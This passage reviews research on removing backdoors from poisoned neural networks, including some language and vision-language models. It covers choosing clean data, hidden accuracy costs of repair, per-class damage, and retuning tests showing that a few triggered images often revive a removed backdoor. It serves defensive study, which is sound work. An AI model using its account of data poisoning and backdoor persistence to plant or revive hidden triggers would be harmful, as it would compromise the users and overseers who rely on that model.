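A defender who has the poisoned training data may be able to pick out images that are probably clean. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, choose 2,500 images by taking those with the lowest loss under the backdoored network, in equal numbers from each class. They use these images to set upper limits on the network's activations, because triggers often make activations unusually high, and then fine-tune only the final layer.

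Choosing images by low loss risks selecting poisoned ones, because a backdoored network has learned to give them their false labels. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) note in *META-SIFT* that poisoned images usually have a lower loss than clean ones. Xu and colleagues don't report how many poisoned images they selected, but their results suggest there were few. They compared their activation limits with those from an earlier method that uses a separate clean set. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, attack success after applying the limits differed by less than one point between the two methods for all three attacks. If many of the selected images had contained the trigger, the limits would probably have let its high activations through.

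After fine-tuning, attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 6.6% and 8.9%, but clean accuracy had fallen by 4 to 10 points. On CIFAR-100, attack success was below 0.5%, and accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points. Selecting more images helped at first, then lowered accuracy and raised attack success, probably because the selection included more poisoned images.

Even a few poisoned images in the clean set can ruin a repair. Zeng and colleagues tested this by adding poisoned images to clean sets of 1,000 traffic signs, which they used to remove a BadNets backdoor. I-BAU reduced attack success to 12.6% with an entirely clean set, but only to 81.8% when eight images were poisoned. With Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, attack success after the repair rose from 18.8% to 62.7% when 30 images were poisoned. A poisoned image pairs the trigger with the attacker's label, so training on it strengthens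 the backdoor. Choosing the 1,000 images at random from the training data would be far worse, because 5% of that data was poisoned in this test and the set would include about 50 poisoned images.

People are good at spotting false labels but not clean-label poison, which consists of poisoned images with correct labels. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. If clean-label poison made up 1% of the data, inspectors who missed that share would leave eight or nine poisoned images in every 1,000. About that many defeated I-BAU, but those images had false labels, and clean-label ones may do more or less damage.

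META-SIFT selects clean data automatically. It divides the training data so that a network trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other, which should separate clean images from poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets contained no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks, and that repairs using them worked about as well as repairs using a trusted clean set. Even a perfectly clean set may not be enough, because Lee and colleagues found that some backdoors persist when people reuse a network on clean data.

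## What a repair costs in accuracy

Papers usually report a repair's effect on accuracy as a single number, the drop in the backdoored network's clean accuracy. That number can be misleading because mode-connectivity repair also lowered the accuracy of networks without backdoors.

The reported drop in accuracy combines three effects. Removing the backdoor may damage weights that the ordinary task also uses. The method may lower the accuracy of any network, poisoned or not. A repair that includes further training can also raise accuracy if the network was poorly trained to begin with. A one-point drop could therefore be a two-point loss from pruning and a one-point gain from further training, with no loss from removing the backdoor itself.

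### Repairing a network that has no backdoor

To measure what a method does to any network, Xu and colleagues ran each repair on never-poisoned twins as well as on the victims. They call the twin's loss the "tare", after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. With $A$ for clean accuracy, the two costs are

$$c_{\text{reported}} = A(\text{victim}) - A(\text{repaired victim}), \qquad c_{\text{twin}} = A(\text{twin}) - A(\text{repaired twin}).$$

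The table gives both in percentage points for BackdoorBench's BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, averaged over 11 training runs. All six methods removed the backdoor every time.

| Method | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
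| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |

Fine-tuning hardly harms a network without a backdoor. Fine-pruning seems to improve the victim slightly but costs the twin a point, and SAU and I-BAU cost the twin more than the victim. (Most of these twins had seen ten poisoned images, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. Twins with no poison at all changed the losses by at most 0.35 points.)

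The twin's loss matters to a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}} + p\,c_{\text{reported}}.$$

This is $0.13 + 0.88p$ for fine-tuning and $1.05 - 1.27p$ for fine-pruning. Fine-tuning has the lower value when $p$ is below about 0.43, although the reported accuracy losses alone favour fine-pruning. Xu and colleagues found four pairs of methods on BadNets whose order also depends on $p$, but found no statistically significant reversals for WaNet or Blended.

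### Why the remainder is not the price of removal

The BadNets victims began at about 91.6% accuracy and the twins at 93.7%. SAU brought the victims to 90.3% and the twins to 91.0%, and I-BAU brought them to 87.8% and 88.0%. Both kinds of network ended at nearly the same accuracy, so the twins probably lost more because they started higher. This makes it unreliable to measure the effect of removing the backdoor by subtracting the twins' loss from the victims'. For SAU, that subtraction would imply that removal raised accuracy by 1.31 points.

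One could instead compare the two networks' accuracy after the repair. The repaired twin was more accurate by 2.94 points with fine-tuning, 0.76 with SAU and 0.21 with I-BAU, so all three differences are now positive. The two calculations always differ by the 2.06-point gap that existed before the repair, and these four accuracies don't show how much of that gap to count as accuracy lost by removing the backdoor.

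Xu and colleagues tested whether a gap in starting accuracy alone could produce a "difference" like the one in the table. They made never-poisoned networks slightly less accurate in two ways, then compared how repair affected them and their normal counterparts. Because none of these networks had a backdoor, the true accuracy loss from removing one would be zero.

| How they weakened the network | Starting gap | Difference after repair |
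|---|---|---|
| 1% of labels wrong | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| 3% of labels wrong | 1.21 | −0.65 |
| 90% of the training data | 0.38 | +0.01 |
| 75% of the training data | 1.12 | +0.25 |

Fine-tuning on clean data can undo the harm from wrong labels, so the networks trained with wrong labels caught up with the twins. It didn't make up for missing training data. If the trends continue to a gap of 2.06 points, the difference would be −1.14 for wrong labels and +0.41 for missing data.

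Averaged over the six methods above and Neural Cleanse, the reported accuracy loss was 2.34 points and the difference was 0.36. Correcting for the starting gap would change the difference to about 1.5 points or about zero, depending on which kind of damage poisoning resembles. The poisoned networks behaved more like those with missing data, but this evidence is too uncertain to settle the matter because it relies on extrapolating far from two measurements on a different set of networks. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend printing the twin's loss beside the reported loss, without subtracting anything.

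### Victims whose training never settled

BackdoorBench trains its WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP models on a faulty schedule that never reduces the step size, which also distorts how much accuracy the models appear to lose in repair. To isolate the effect, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the results, with the right-hand column averaged over fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

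| Training recipe | Step size reduced? | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning | Cost of fine-tuning | Average cost, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | No | 91.50% | 93.49% | −1.99 | −1.84 |
| WaNet, changed | Yes | 94.18% | 93.67% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Yes | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| BadNets, changed | No | 91.09% | 93.38% | −2.29 | −2.08 |

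Fine-tuning brought all four kinds of twin to between 93.4% and 93.7% accuracy, although they had started up to three points apart. The accuracy lost to fine-tuning is therefore roughly the starting accuracy minus a level that depends on the repair. In all 44 training runs, the average change in accuracy was in the direction predicted from the schedule. The same thing happened with BPP, on CIFAR-100, and in a second toolkit when Xu and colleagues cut its WaNet training short. Some methods don't bring models to a fixed level, however. Accuracy after I-BAU varied with the starting accuracy, as did accuracy after fine-pruning on CIFAR-100.

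Someone who downloads one of these under-trained networks can gain accuracy by fine-tuning it. But the gain comes from finishing the training, so it doesn't show that a backdoor can be removed without losing accuracy. With the training schedule corrected, the average gain on the networks backdoored with WaNet shrank from about three points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Lin and colleagues reported that average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after repair with TSBD, a two-stage method that ranks neurons by how far unlearning moves their weights. That gain becomes a loss if the two under-trained attacks are left out of the average. Xu and colleagues ran the released code on WaNet twins. Under the supplied schedule the twins gained 1.11 points, which was 38% of the victims' gain, but under the corrected schedule they lost 2.59 points.

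A second method, CGD, uses the image-text model CLIP to separate poisoned training data from clean data. Its paper reports a 3.4% gain for WaNet. In the new tests, the twins accounted for 66% of the gain, and they lost 0.41 points after the schedule was corrected.

Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full, and these were the only two whose claim of repair without accuracy loss depended decisively on under-trained victim models. Under-training also has little effect on how methods rank within one attack, since every method starts from the same victim model. It matters when someone treats a gain in accuracy as evidence that a repair does not reduce accuracy, or compares accuracy losses across attacks.

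### Settings that change the cost

The accuracy lost in a repair can depend more on the size of the clean set than on the choice of method. Xu and colleagues repaired ten CIFAR-10 networks that had never been poisoned, using different amounts of clean data. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels each time, and both methods trained for ten epochs.

| Clean data, as a share of the training set | Loss from fine-pruning | Loss from fine-tuning |
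|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 |

Pruning lowers accuracy by the same amount whatever the size of the clean set, but the network recovers more of that loss with more clean data. Fine-tuning for a fixed number of epochs, by contrast, takes more training steps on a larger set. At first, the extra steps move the network further from its original weights and lower its accuracy, and they stop lowering accuracy only with much more data. Fine-tuning loses little accuracy at 1%, but at that size it removed none of the ten backdoors in the matching poisoned networks.

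Four well-known repair papers reported accuracy losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points for their own methods. The losses in the fine-pruning column span almost that range, even though the models had no backdoor and the method stayed the same, so losses from papers that used different amounts of clean data are not comparable.

For Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the accuracy loss depends on how the defender chooses the pruning threshold. BackdoorBench's rule is based on attack success. In a twin network, which has no backdoor, differences in attack success are noise, so under this rule the defender sometimes prunes nothing. A twin's accuracy loss ranged from 0 to 8.84 points across training runs. With a rule that doesn't use attack success, the average loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on the BadNets twins and from 1.78 to 6.79 on the WaNet twins.

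A more cautious rule weakens the repair. On their own networks, Xu and colleagues limited the accuracy loss on held-out clean data to two points. With this limit, the method lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and removed the backdoor from only three of 14 networks. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons removed it from five of eight networks and wrecked two of them, with an average accuracy loss of 7.67 points.

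In large language models, the accuracy lost in a repair can depend even on which clean examples are used, so a single run is a poor measure of a method. Xu and colleagues applied Fine-Mixing, which mixes weights before fine-tuning, to a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B model. They repeated the repair with three random sets of 2,000 clean examples and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All three repairs removed the backdoor, but accuracy rose by 0.45 points with the first set, fell by 8.60 with the second and rose by 0.70 with the third. The twin's losses also varied, from 0.60 to 4.50 points.

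### Losses that the average hides

Even an accurately measured average can conceal serious damage to a few classes. In Song and colleagues' study, the loss for class $c$ is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $A_c$ is clean accuracy on that class. If one of $C$ equally common classes loses $\delta$ points and the others don't change, average accuracy falls by only $\delta/C$. With 100 classes, a 50-point loss on one of them lowers the average by half a point. Gains elsewhere can hide the loss completely.

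Song and colleagues tested six repairs with 5% clean data. For each method, they tried several settings or stopping points and kept the most accurate network whose attack success rate was at most 10%. D3 (distance-driven detoxification) moves the weights away from their starting point. Some of the results follow, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Repair | Change in average accuracy | Mean loss in the worst-hit fifth of classes | Loss in the worst-hit class |
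|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-pruning | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| German traffic signs, Input-Aware | I-BAU | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

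In both BadNets tests of Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the attacker's target class lost the most accuracy. On CIFAR-10, no other class lost more than about two points. The pruned neurons had probably pushed images towards the target class, and the network also needed some of them to recognise genuine members of that class.

In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, however, the target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition. A defender who has guessed the target class therefore can't rely on checking that class alone. Repairs also differed in which classes they damaged most. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes of two methods, typically only about a fifth of the classes on at least one list appeared on both.

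Some of the smaller losses may be chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so ten extra mistakes amount to a ten-point loss, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad even if a repair only changes which images the network gets wrong, not how many. Chance can't plausibly explain a 52-point loss, or a 15-point loss on CIFAR-10, where each class has 1,000 test images. But Song and colleagues did not repair matching networks trained without poisoned data, so we can't tell from their results whether the backdoor had anything to do with the losses.

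The gains in average accuracy should also be interpreted cautiously. Fine-pruning gained 5.17 points on the Input-Aware victim, whose starting accuracy of 63.6% was the lowest of the three CIFAR-100 victims. Further training may have helped because the network was poorly trained, as it did in the schedule experiments. For WaNet, Song and colleagues used a schedule that does reduce the step size, so BackdoorBench's flaw doesn't affect those results.

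A defender who has enough clean images of each class can measure accuracy class by class, which isn't true of attack success. With 2,500 images spread over 100 classes, each class has only about 25, enough to detect a drop like the 52-point one but not a loss of a few points.

### Harder datasets

Abad and colleagues recommend that every defence paper report clean accuracy after applying the defence to a network without a backdoor. Most of the 183 papers they reviewed don't discuss this case, and fewer than half report clean accuracy at all.

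They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with default settings, some on networks that had never been poisoned. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four network designs, clean accuracy after I-BAU was 39.6% without poisoning and between 38.2% and 40.2% at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. BadExpert, a defence that screens inputs and leaves the classifier unchanged, kept clean accuracy at about 82%. The backdoor therefore accounted for almost none of I-BAU's large loss, which agrees with the twin results on CIFAR-10. Poisoning made more difference with NAD, after which clean accuracy was 68.3% without poisoning and 62.1% at a 20% poisoning rate.

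On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, I-BAU and NAD severely damaged clean accuracy in every network design. Abad and colleagues did not tune the methods, and default settings chosen for small datasets may work poorly on ImageNet. Better settings might have preserved more accuracy, but a defender would have to find them with little guidance from results on small benchmarks.

Some repairs leave the network unusable. *InstantForget* (2026) reports six runs of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning in which clean accuracy fell to about 10% while the BadNets trigger still worked every time. A network that assigns every image to the target class would give these scores. The method creates such a network before it chooses which neurons to prune, so an implementation fault may have left it in that state. Xu and colleagues also had 48 runs of this method in which the attack success rate was low only because the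 repair had destroyed the network. A defender who measured clean accuracy would notice such a failure, but would still have no repaired network.

### Computing time

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers they reviewed report how long a defence takes to run. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each on average. Some defences did not finish within ten hours. Some ran faster when the network had no backdoor, and others ran slower.

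For large language models, *Lethe* (2025) reports training times of 20 to 35 minutes for its method and more than 150 minutes for plain fine-tuning and NAD. Lethe uses a small clean set, trains with LoRA, and then merges models. Fine-pruning with 10% of the clean samples took about as long as Lethe, so much of the time saved over plain fine-tuning may come from training on less data.

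## Whether a repaired model relearns its backdoor too easily

Removing a backdoor can mean that the attacker's trigger no longer works, which a low attack success rate shows. It can also mean that the model would relearn the backdoor no more easily than a model that never had it. A repair can achieve the first without the second, for example by cutting the link between a trigger detector and the output but leaving the detector in place. The trigger then fails, but very little training would make it work again.

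The speed of relearning is therefore evidence about what a repair left behind. Take the small network used for merging,

$$z = p + v\,\text{ReLU}(uq),$$

where $p$ is the resemblance to an airplane, $q$ marks the white square and the answer is "airplane" when $z$ is above 2. Suppose a repair has set $v$ to 0 and left the detector at $u = 3$. In a never-poisoned network, $v$ is also 0 and $u$ happens to be 0.1. Both networks give a frog with $p = 0.5$ and the white square a score of 0.5, so no test with the trigger can tell them apart.

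Now we train both networks on that frog with a desired score of 3, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-3)^2$ and steps of size 0.1. The gradient for $v$ is proportional to the detector's output, which is 3 in the repaired network and 0.1 in the never-poisoned one. In the repaired network, one step raises $v$ to 0.75 and the score to 2.75, which restores the backdoor. The never-poisoned network needs 16 steps, and its score is only 0.52 after five.

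### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied this idea to real repairs, including their own 2023 method, Feature Shift Tuning. For CIFAR-10, they trained each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 images, almost all of them clean to preserve accuracy. The rest carried the trigger of the attack being tested, with five such images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for the clean-label patch.

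They deliberately kept the numbers this small because ten BadNets images would have made the comparison uninformative, substantially raising attack success even in a network that had never been trained on the trigger.

The test has two reference networks, one trained without poisoned data and one that had the backdoor. The researchers repaired the second by fine-tuning it on clean images, after adding the real trigger to 10% of them and keeping their correct labels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows what a repair could achieve with that knowledge. The table gives attack success for a ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to answer correctly despite it.

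| Network | Average before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Clean-label patch after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
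| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 92.1% |

Across all of Min and colleagues' tests, models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired with Feature Shift Tuning regained about 85%. The researchers had picked the pruning threshold that gave the best repair, so a badly chosen setting can't explain the pruning result.

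The backdoor did not always return. With 1% poisoning, a Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and retuning, below the never-poisoned network's 2.8%. In a DenseNet, a deeper design, FT-SAM limited the clean-label patch to 12.2%. These are exceptions, and the gap between repaired and never-poisoned networks is usually very large.

Whoever runs the test needs to be able to change the repaired network's weights and to have images with the original trigger. An attacker with that much access doesn't need a leftover backdoor, since a few more poisoned images would plant a fresh one in any network. The nearest realistic case is a user who fine-tunes the repaired network on data that the attacker has slightly poisoned, and even there the leftovers save the attacker only a handful of images. The test is more useful as a diagnosis. (Min and colleagues also turned the result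 into an attack that only alters the input, which belongs with altered triggers.)

### Mixing the backdoored and repaired weights

To find out why repair with the true trigger held up so much better, Min and colleagues looked at the straight line in weight space between the backdoored network, with weights $W_0$, and its repaired version, with weights $W_1$. (Unlike mode-connectivity repair, this involves no training.) At each point they measured

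$$\mathcal{E}_t(W_0, W_1; D) = \mathcal{E}\big((1-t)W_0 + tW_1;\, D\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $D$ is a set of triggered test images and $\mathcal{E}$ is the share of them that do not get the attacker's label, or one minus the attack success rate. At $t = 1$ the network is the repaired one, and lower values of $t$ mix in more of the backdoored weights.

If attack success rises soon after $t$ drops below 1, a small change to the repaired network's weights is enough to restore the backdoor. The same is true of the small network, whose backdoored version has $v = 2$ and $u = 3$. When its weights are mixed with those of the repaired version ($v = 0$, $u = 3$), the frog with the white square is classified as an "airplane" again once the backdoored weights make up 25% of the mixture. With the never-poisoned version ($v = 0$, $u = 0.1$), it takes 49%, because both $v$ and $u$ have to increase.

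In the real networks, repair with the true trigger kept attack success at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up about 80% of the mixture. Most other repaired networks regained more than 20% attack success soon after the backdoored weights passed half of the mixture. Error on clean images barely rose for any mixture, so the mixtures still worked as classifiers and the changes in attack success reflect the backdoor. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual repairs stop too soon, at the nearest weights where the trigger happens to fail.

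Retuning need not follow the straight line back to the backdoored model. The analysis also lacks a never-poisoned model for reference. A separately trained network couldn't serve as one, because its neurons would usually be in a different order, so the natural comparison is only with the model repaired using the true trigger.

### Path-Aware Minimization

If stopping too soon is the problem, a repair should keep going after the trigger has failed. Path-Aware Minimization, the remedy from Min and colleagues, does this by computing each training step at a point closer to the backdoored network:

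$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert_2}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a mixture of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ is the length of the step back. The procedure is:

1. Use BTI-DBF to reconstruct a trigger, and add it to clean images.
2. Start from the backdoored weights $W_0$.
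3. From the current weights $W$, take a step of length $\rho$ towards $W_0$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss there, on a batch that may include both kinds of image.
5. Return to $W$, apply that gradient, and repeat from step 3.

In the small network, suppose only $v$ changes. Ordinary training on frogs with the white square stops at $v = 0$, when the trigger adds nothing to the score. With $\rho = 0.5$, training continues until the trigger would add nothing even if $v$ were 0.5 higher, which happens at $v = -0.5$. An attacker then has to raise $v$ by 1.0 instead of 0.5 to bring the backdoor back. The method adds this safety margin but doesn't quite erase the backdoor, because the detector is still there, with $u = 3$.

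These are the averages with 5% poisoning, over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before and after repair | Attack success after repair | After retuning | Never-poisoned network after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57%, 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14%, 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.79% |
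| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60%, 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83%, 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.85% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10%, 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 1.36% |

The paper's text reports an average attack success rate below 4.5% after retuning on all three datasets, but its tables show 4.55% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet. The excess on CIFAR-10 is trivial. On Tiny ImageNet, the SSBA backdoor's success rate rose back to 14.3%, compared with 2.7% in the never-poisoned network. The repair also reduced accuracy there by nearly five points, more than the "around 2%" the paper reports. Still, every other repair in the comparison did far worse after retuning.

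The step towards the backdoored network seems to make the difference. BTI-DBF uses the same reconstructed triggers without that step, and its networks returned to 92.1% on the ResNet-18. Min and colleagues also combined the reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which computes its gradient at the worst nearby weights instead of at weights nearer the backdoored network. Networks repaired with that combination returned to 96.5%.

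The defender has to choose $\rho$. For a Blended backdoor, attack success after retuning was 33.3% with $\rho = 0.1$, 10.1% with 0.3, 2.7% with 0.5 and 0.3% with 0.9. Over the same range, clean accuracy after the repair fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't match $\rho$ to it. Min and colleagues advise choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed floor, such as 92%, which the defender can check using only clean data.

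### A rerun with ten attacks

The quality of the triggers that Path-Aware Minimization reconstructs limits how well it works. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. Several of these attacks entangle the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which makes the trigger hard to reconstruct.

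| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| With the true trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
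| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |

Not all of the right-hand column is relearning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, for instance, left the Narcissus attack at 97.5% before any retuning.

BI-BAU, the new method from Zhu and colleagues, trains the network on worst-case images, like the methods described earlier, but adds two sets of terms to the objective. One set protects accuracy, and the other steers the search for worst-case images towards the backdoor and penalises weights that stay close to the backdoored ones. In a test with four attacks, plain worst-case training left attack success at 5.3%, but retuning brought it back to 65.7%. After retuning, attack success was 74.6% with only the accuracy terms added and 6.8% with only the other set. This agrees with Min and colleagues that a repair has to move away from the backdoored weights, and BI-BAU does so without a reconstructed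 trigger. It lowers clean accuracy by about six points over the ten attacks.

The two papers disagree sharply about individual cases. Both tested a BadNets backdoor with 10% poisoning and used five triggered images for retuning. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Min and colleagues found 100% attack success, while Zhu and colleagues found 3.6%. After Path-Aware Minimization, Min and colleagues found 1.5% and Zhu and colleagues found 58.1%. Entangled features can't explain this, because the BadNets trigger is an ordinary patch.

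The retuning sets may have differed. Min and colleagues used about 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the training set, whereas Zhu and colleagues report 0.02%, which would be ten images and may be a misprint. If the figure is correct, a third of the retuning images for BadNets carried the trigger, and the test was much more like planting a new backdoor. Even the networks repaired with the true trigger returned to an attack success rate of 70.8% on Refool, the reflection attack. The main comparison didn't include a never-poisoned network, so we can't tell whether the repair failed or whether any network would learn Refool from two images.

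### What fast relearning can prove

To show that fast relearning comes from a leftover backdoor, a test needs to compare the repaired network with one that went through the same repair but never had the backdoor. The never-poisoned network in Min and colleagues' tests had not been repaired. Pruning a network or fine-tuning it on a small clean set might make it quicker to learn any new pattern, in which case fast relearning would be little evidence that the old backdoor survived.

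Repair with the true trigger partly addresses this worry, because it also involves fine-tuning and did not leave the network easy to retune. But that network had trained on triggered images with correct labels, so it may resist the trigger. After retuning, it scored lower than the never-poisoned network on both Blended and the clean-label patch, as one would expect if it did.

Two further controls would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could apply the same repair and retuning to an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, or they could retune the repaired model on a new trigger. If the never-poisoned model's attack success rate stayed low, or the new trigger took much longer to learn, the fast relearning would have to come from what remained of the old backdoor. Min and colleagues report neither control, but a leftover backdoor is still the likelier explanation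 because the gap is large and appears after many different repairs.

An earlier experiment found a similar result but lacked the same control. Sha and colleagues counted how many epochs it took to plant the same BadNets backdoor again with 1% poison. A clean network needed 15 epochs to reach 82% attack success, while repaired networks passed that level in three to six. How quickly the backdoor returned depended a good deal on the repair method. With 0.1% poison, three epochs raised attack success to only 2.3% after super-fine-tuning, compared with 76.3% after Anti-Backdoor Learning, another defence. Super-fine-tuning's large steps probably move the weights a long way, which would fit the explanation based on distance.

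A repaired network that seems to keep more of its backdoor doesn't always relearn it more easily. Zhu and colleagues also computed a coefficient, taken from earlier work on reactivation and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that measures how closely a repaired network's internal response to the trigger still resembles the backdoored network's. For BadNets it was 0.17 after Shared Adversarial Unlearning and 0.62 after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, so the pruned network seems to have kept far more of the backdoor. Yet after retuning, attack success was only 3.6% for the pruned network and 96.9% for the other. Either the coefficient doesn't capture what retuning exploits, or relearning speed depends on something besides how much of the backdoor remains. Zhu and colleagues present the two measures as complementary evidence for their own method, which does well on both, and don't discuss this mismatch.

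Their formal definition of complete removal also doesn't rule out fast relearning. It requires a repaired network to give the same outputs as a clean one on clean and triggered inputs. The repaired network in the example at the start of this section meets this requirement for the frog, but it relearns the backdoor in one step.

Slow relearning can also mislead, because a model may relearn little when the repair has damaged it overall. Similar tests are used in research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular knowledge or examples. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some versions of Llama-3.1-8B recovered little of the forgotten material only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Checking clean accuracy guards against this mistake. It stayed high in the CIFAR-10 tests of Path-Aware Minimization. When BI-BAU faced attacks that Zhu and colleagues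 designed to evade it, attack success after retuning was only 7.7%, but clean accuracy had fallen from about 92% to 75%, so the low attack success may partly reflect general damage.

The result of a relearning test also depends on its settings. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), a language model recovered hardly any forgotten knowledge when the learning rate for relearning was a tenth of the usual one. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method for slowing relearning under plain gradient descent. On an image generator, its advantage over other methods largely vanished with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. A repaired network that passes one retuning test may fail another with larger steps, so results for several learning rates and numbers of poisoned images would be more informative than a single score.

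Relearning tests on other kinds of model mostly find leftovers, though the controls vary. Yang and colleagues tested backdoors in the adapter of LLaVA-1.5, the layers that connect its image encoder to its language model. Their repair, OrthoPurify, compares how the suspect adapter has changed from its public starting weights with how a few training steps on 64 clean samples change those same weights. It then removes the directions of change that appear only in the suspect adapter:

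$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W\, D D^\top,$$

where $W_{\text{bd}}$ holds the suspect weights, $\Delta W$ is their change from the public ones and the columns of $D$ are the suspicious directions. Along these directions the adapter goes back to weights that never had the backdoor, so relearning ought to be slow.

Yang and colleagues then trained the repaired adapters on 10 to 500 poisoned samples. After fine-pruning or pruning by channel sensitivity, 50 samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate, while the rate rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. They did not test a never-poisoned adapter for comparison, so it is unclear whether OrthoPurify slows relearning enough. The adapter pruned by sensitivity also had less to relearn, because its BadNets backdoor still worked 60% of the time before this training.

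*UNO* (2025) includes the right control for unlearning, a generator retrained without the data to be forgotten. On a dataset of celebrity faces, every unlearned model regained more of the forgotten class than the retrained one did. Results on other datasets were quite different, and a model's behaviour just after unlearning did not predict them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences between methods may be partly noise.

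The clearest evidence that forgotten behaviour can survive in a model comes from fine-tuning the model on other data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers only on examples they hadn't made them forget. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose back to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained without those examples stayed at about 50%. The information can't have come from the fine-tuning data, so it must have remained in the weights.

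The equivalent test for backdoors would be to retune repaired networks on clean images alone. Lin and colleagues had already seen ordinary fine-tuning revive backdoors. If a backdoor returns after this retuning, the repair had not removed it, because the network saw no triggered images from which to relearn it. This version of the test needs poisoned data only to measure the result.

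## Whether an altered trigger still works after repair

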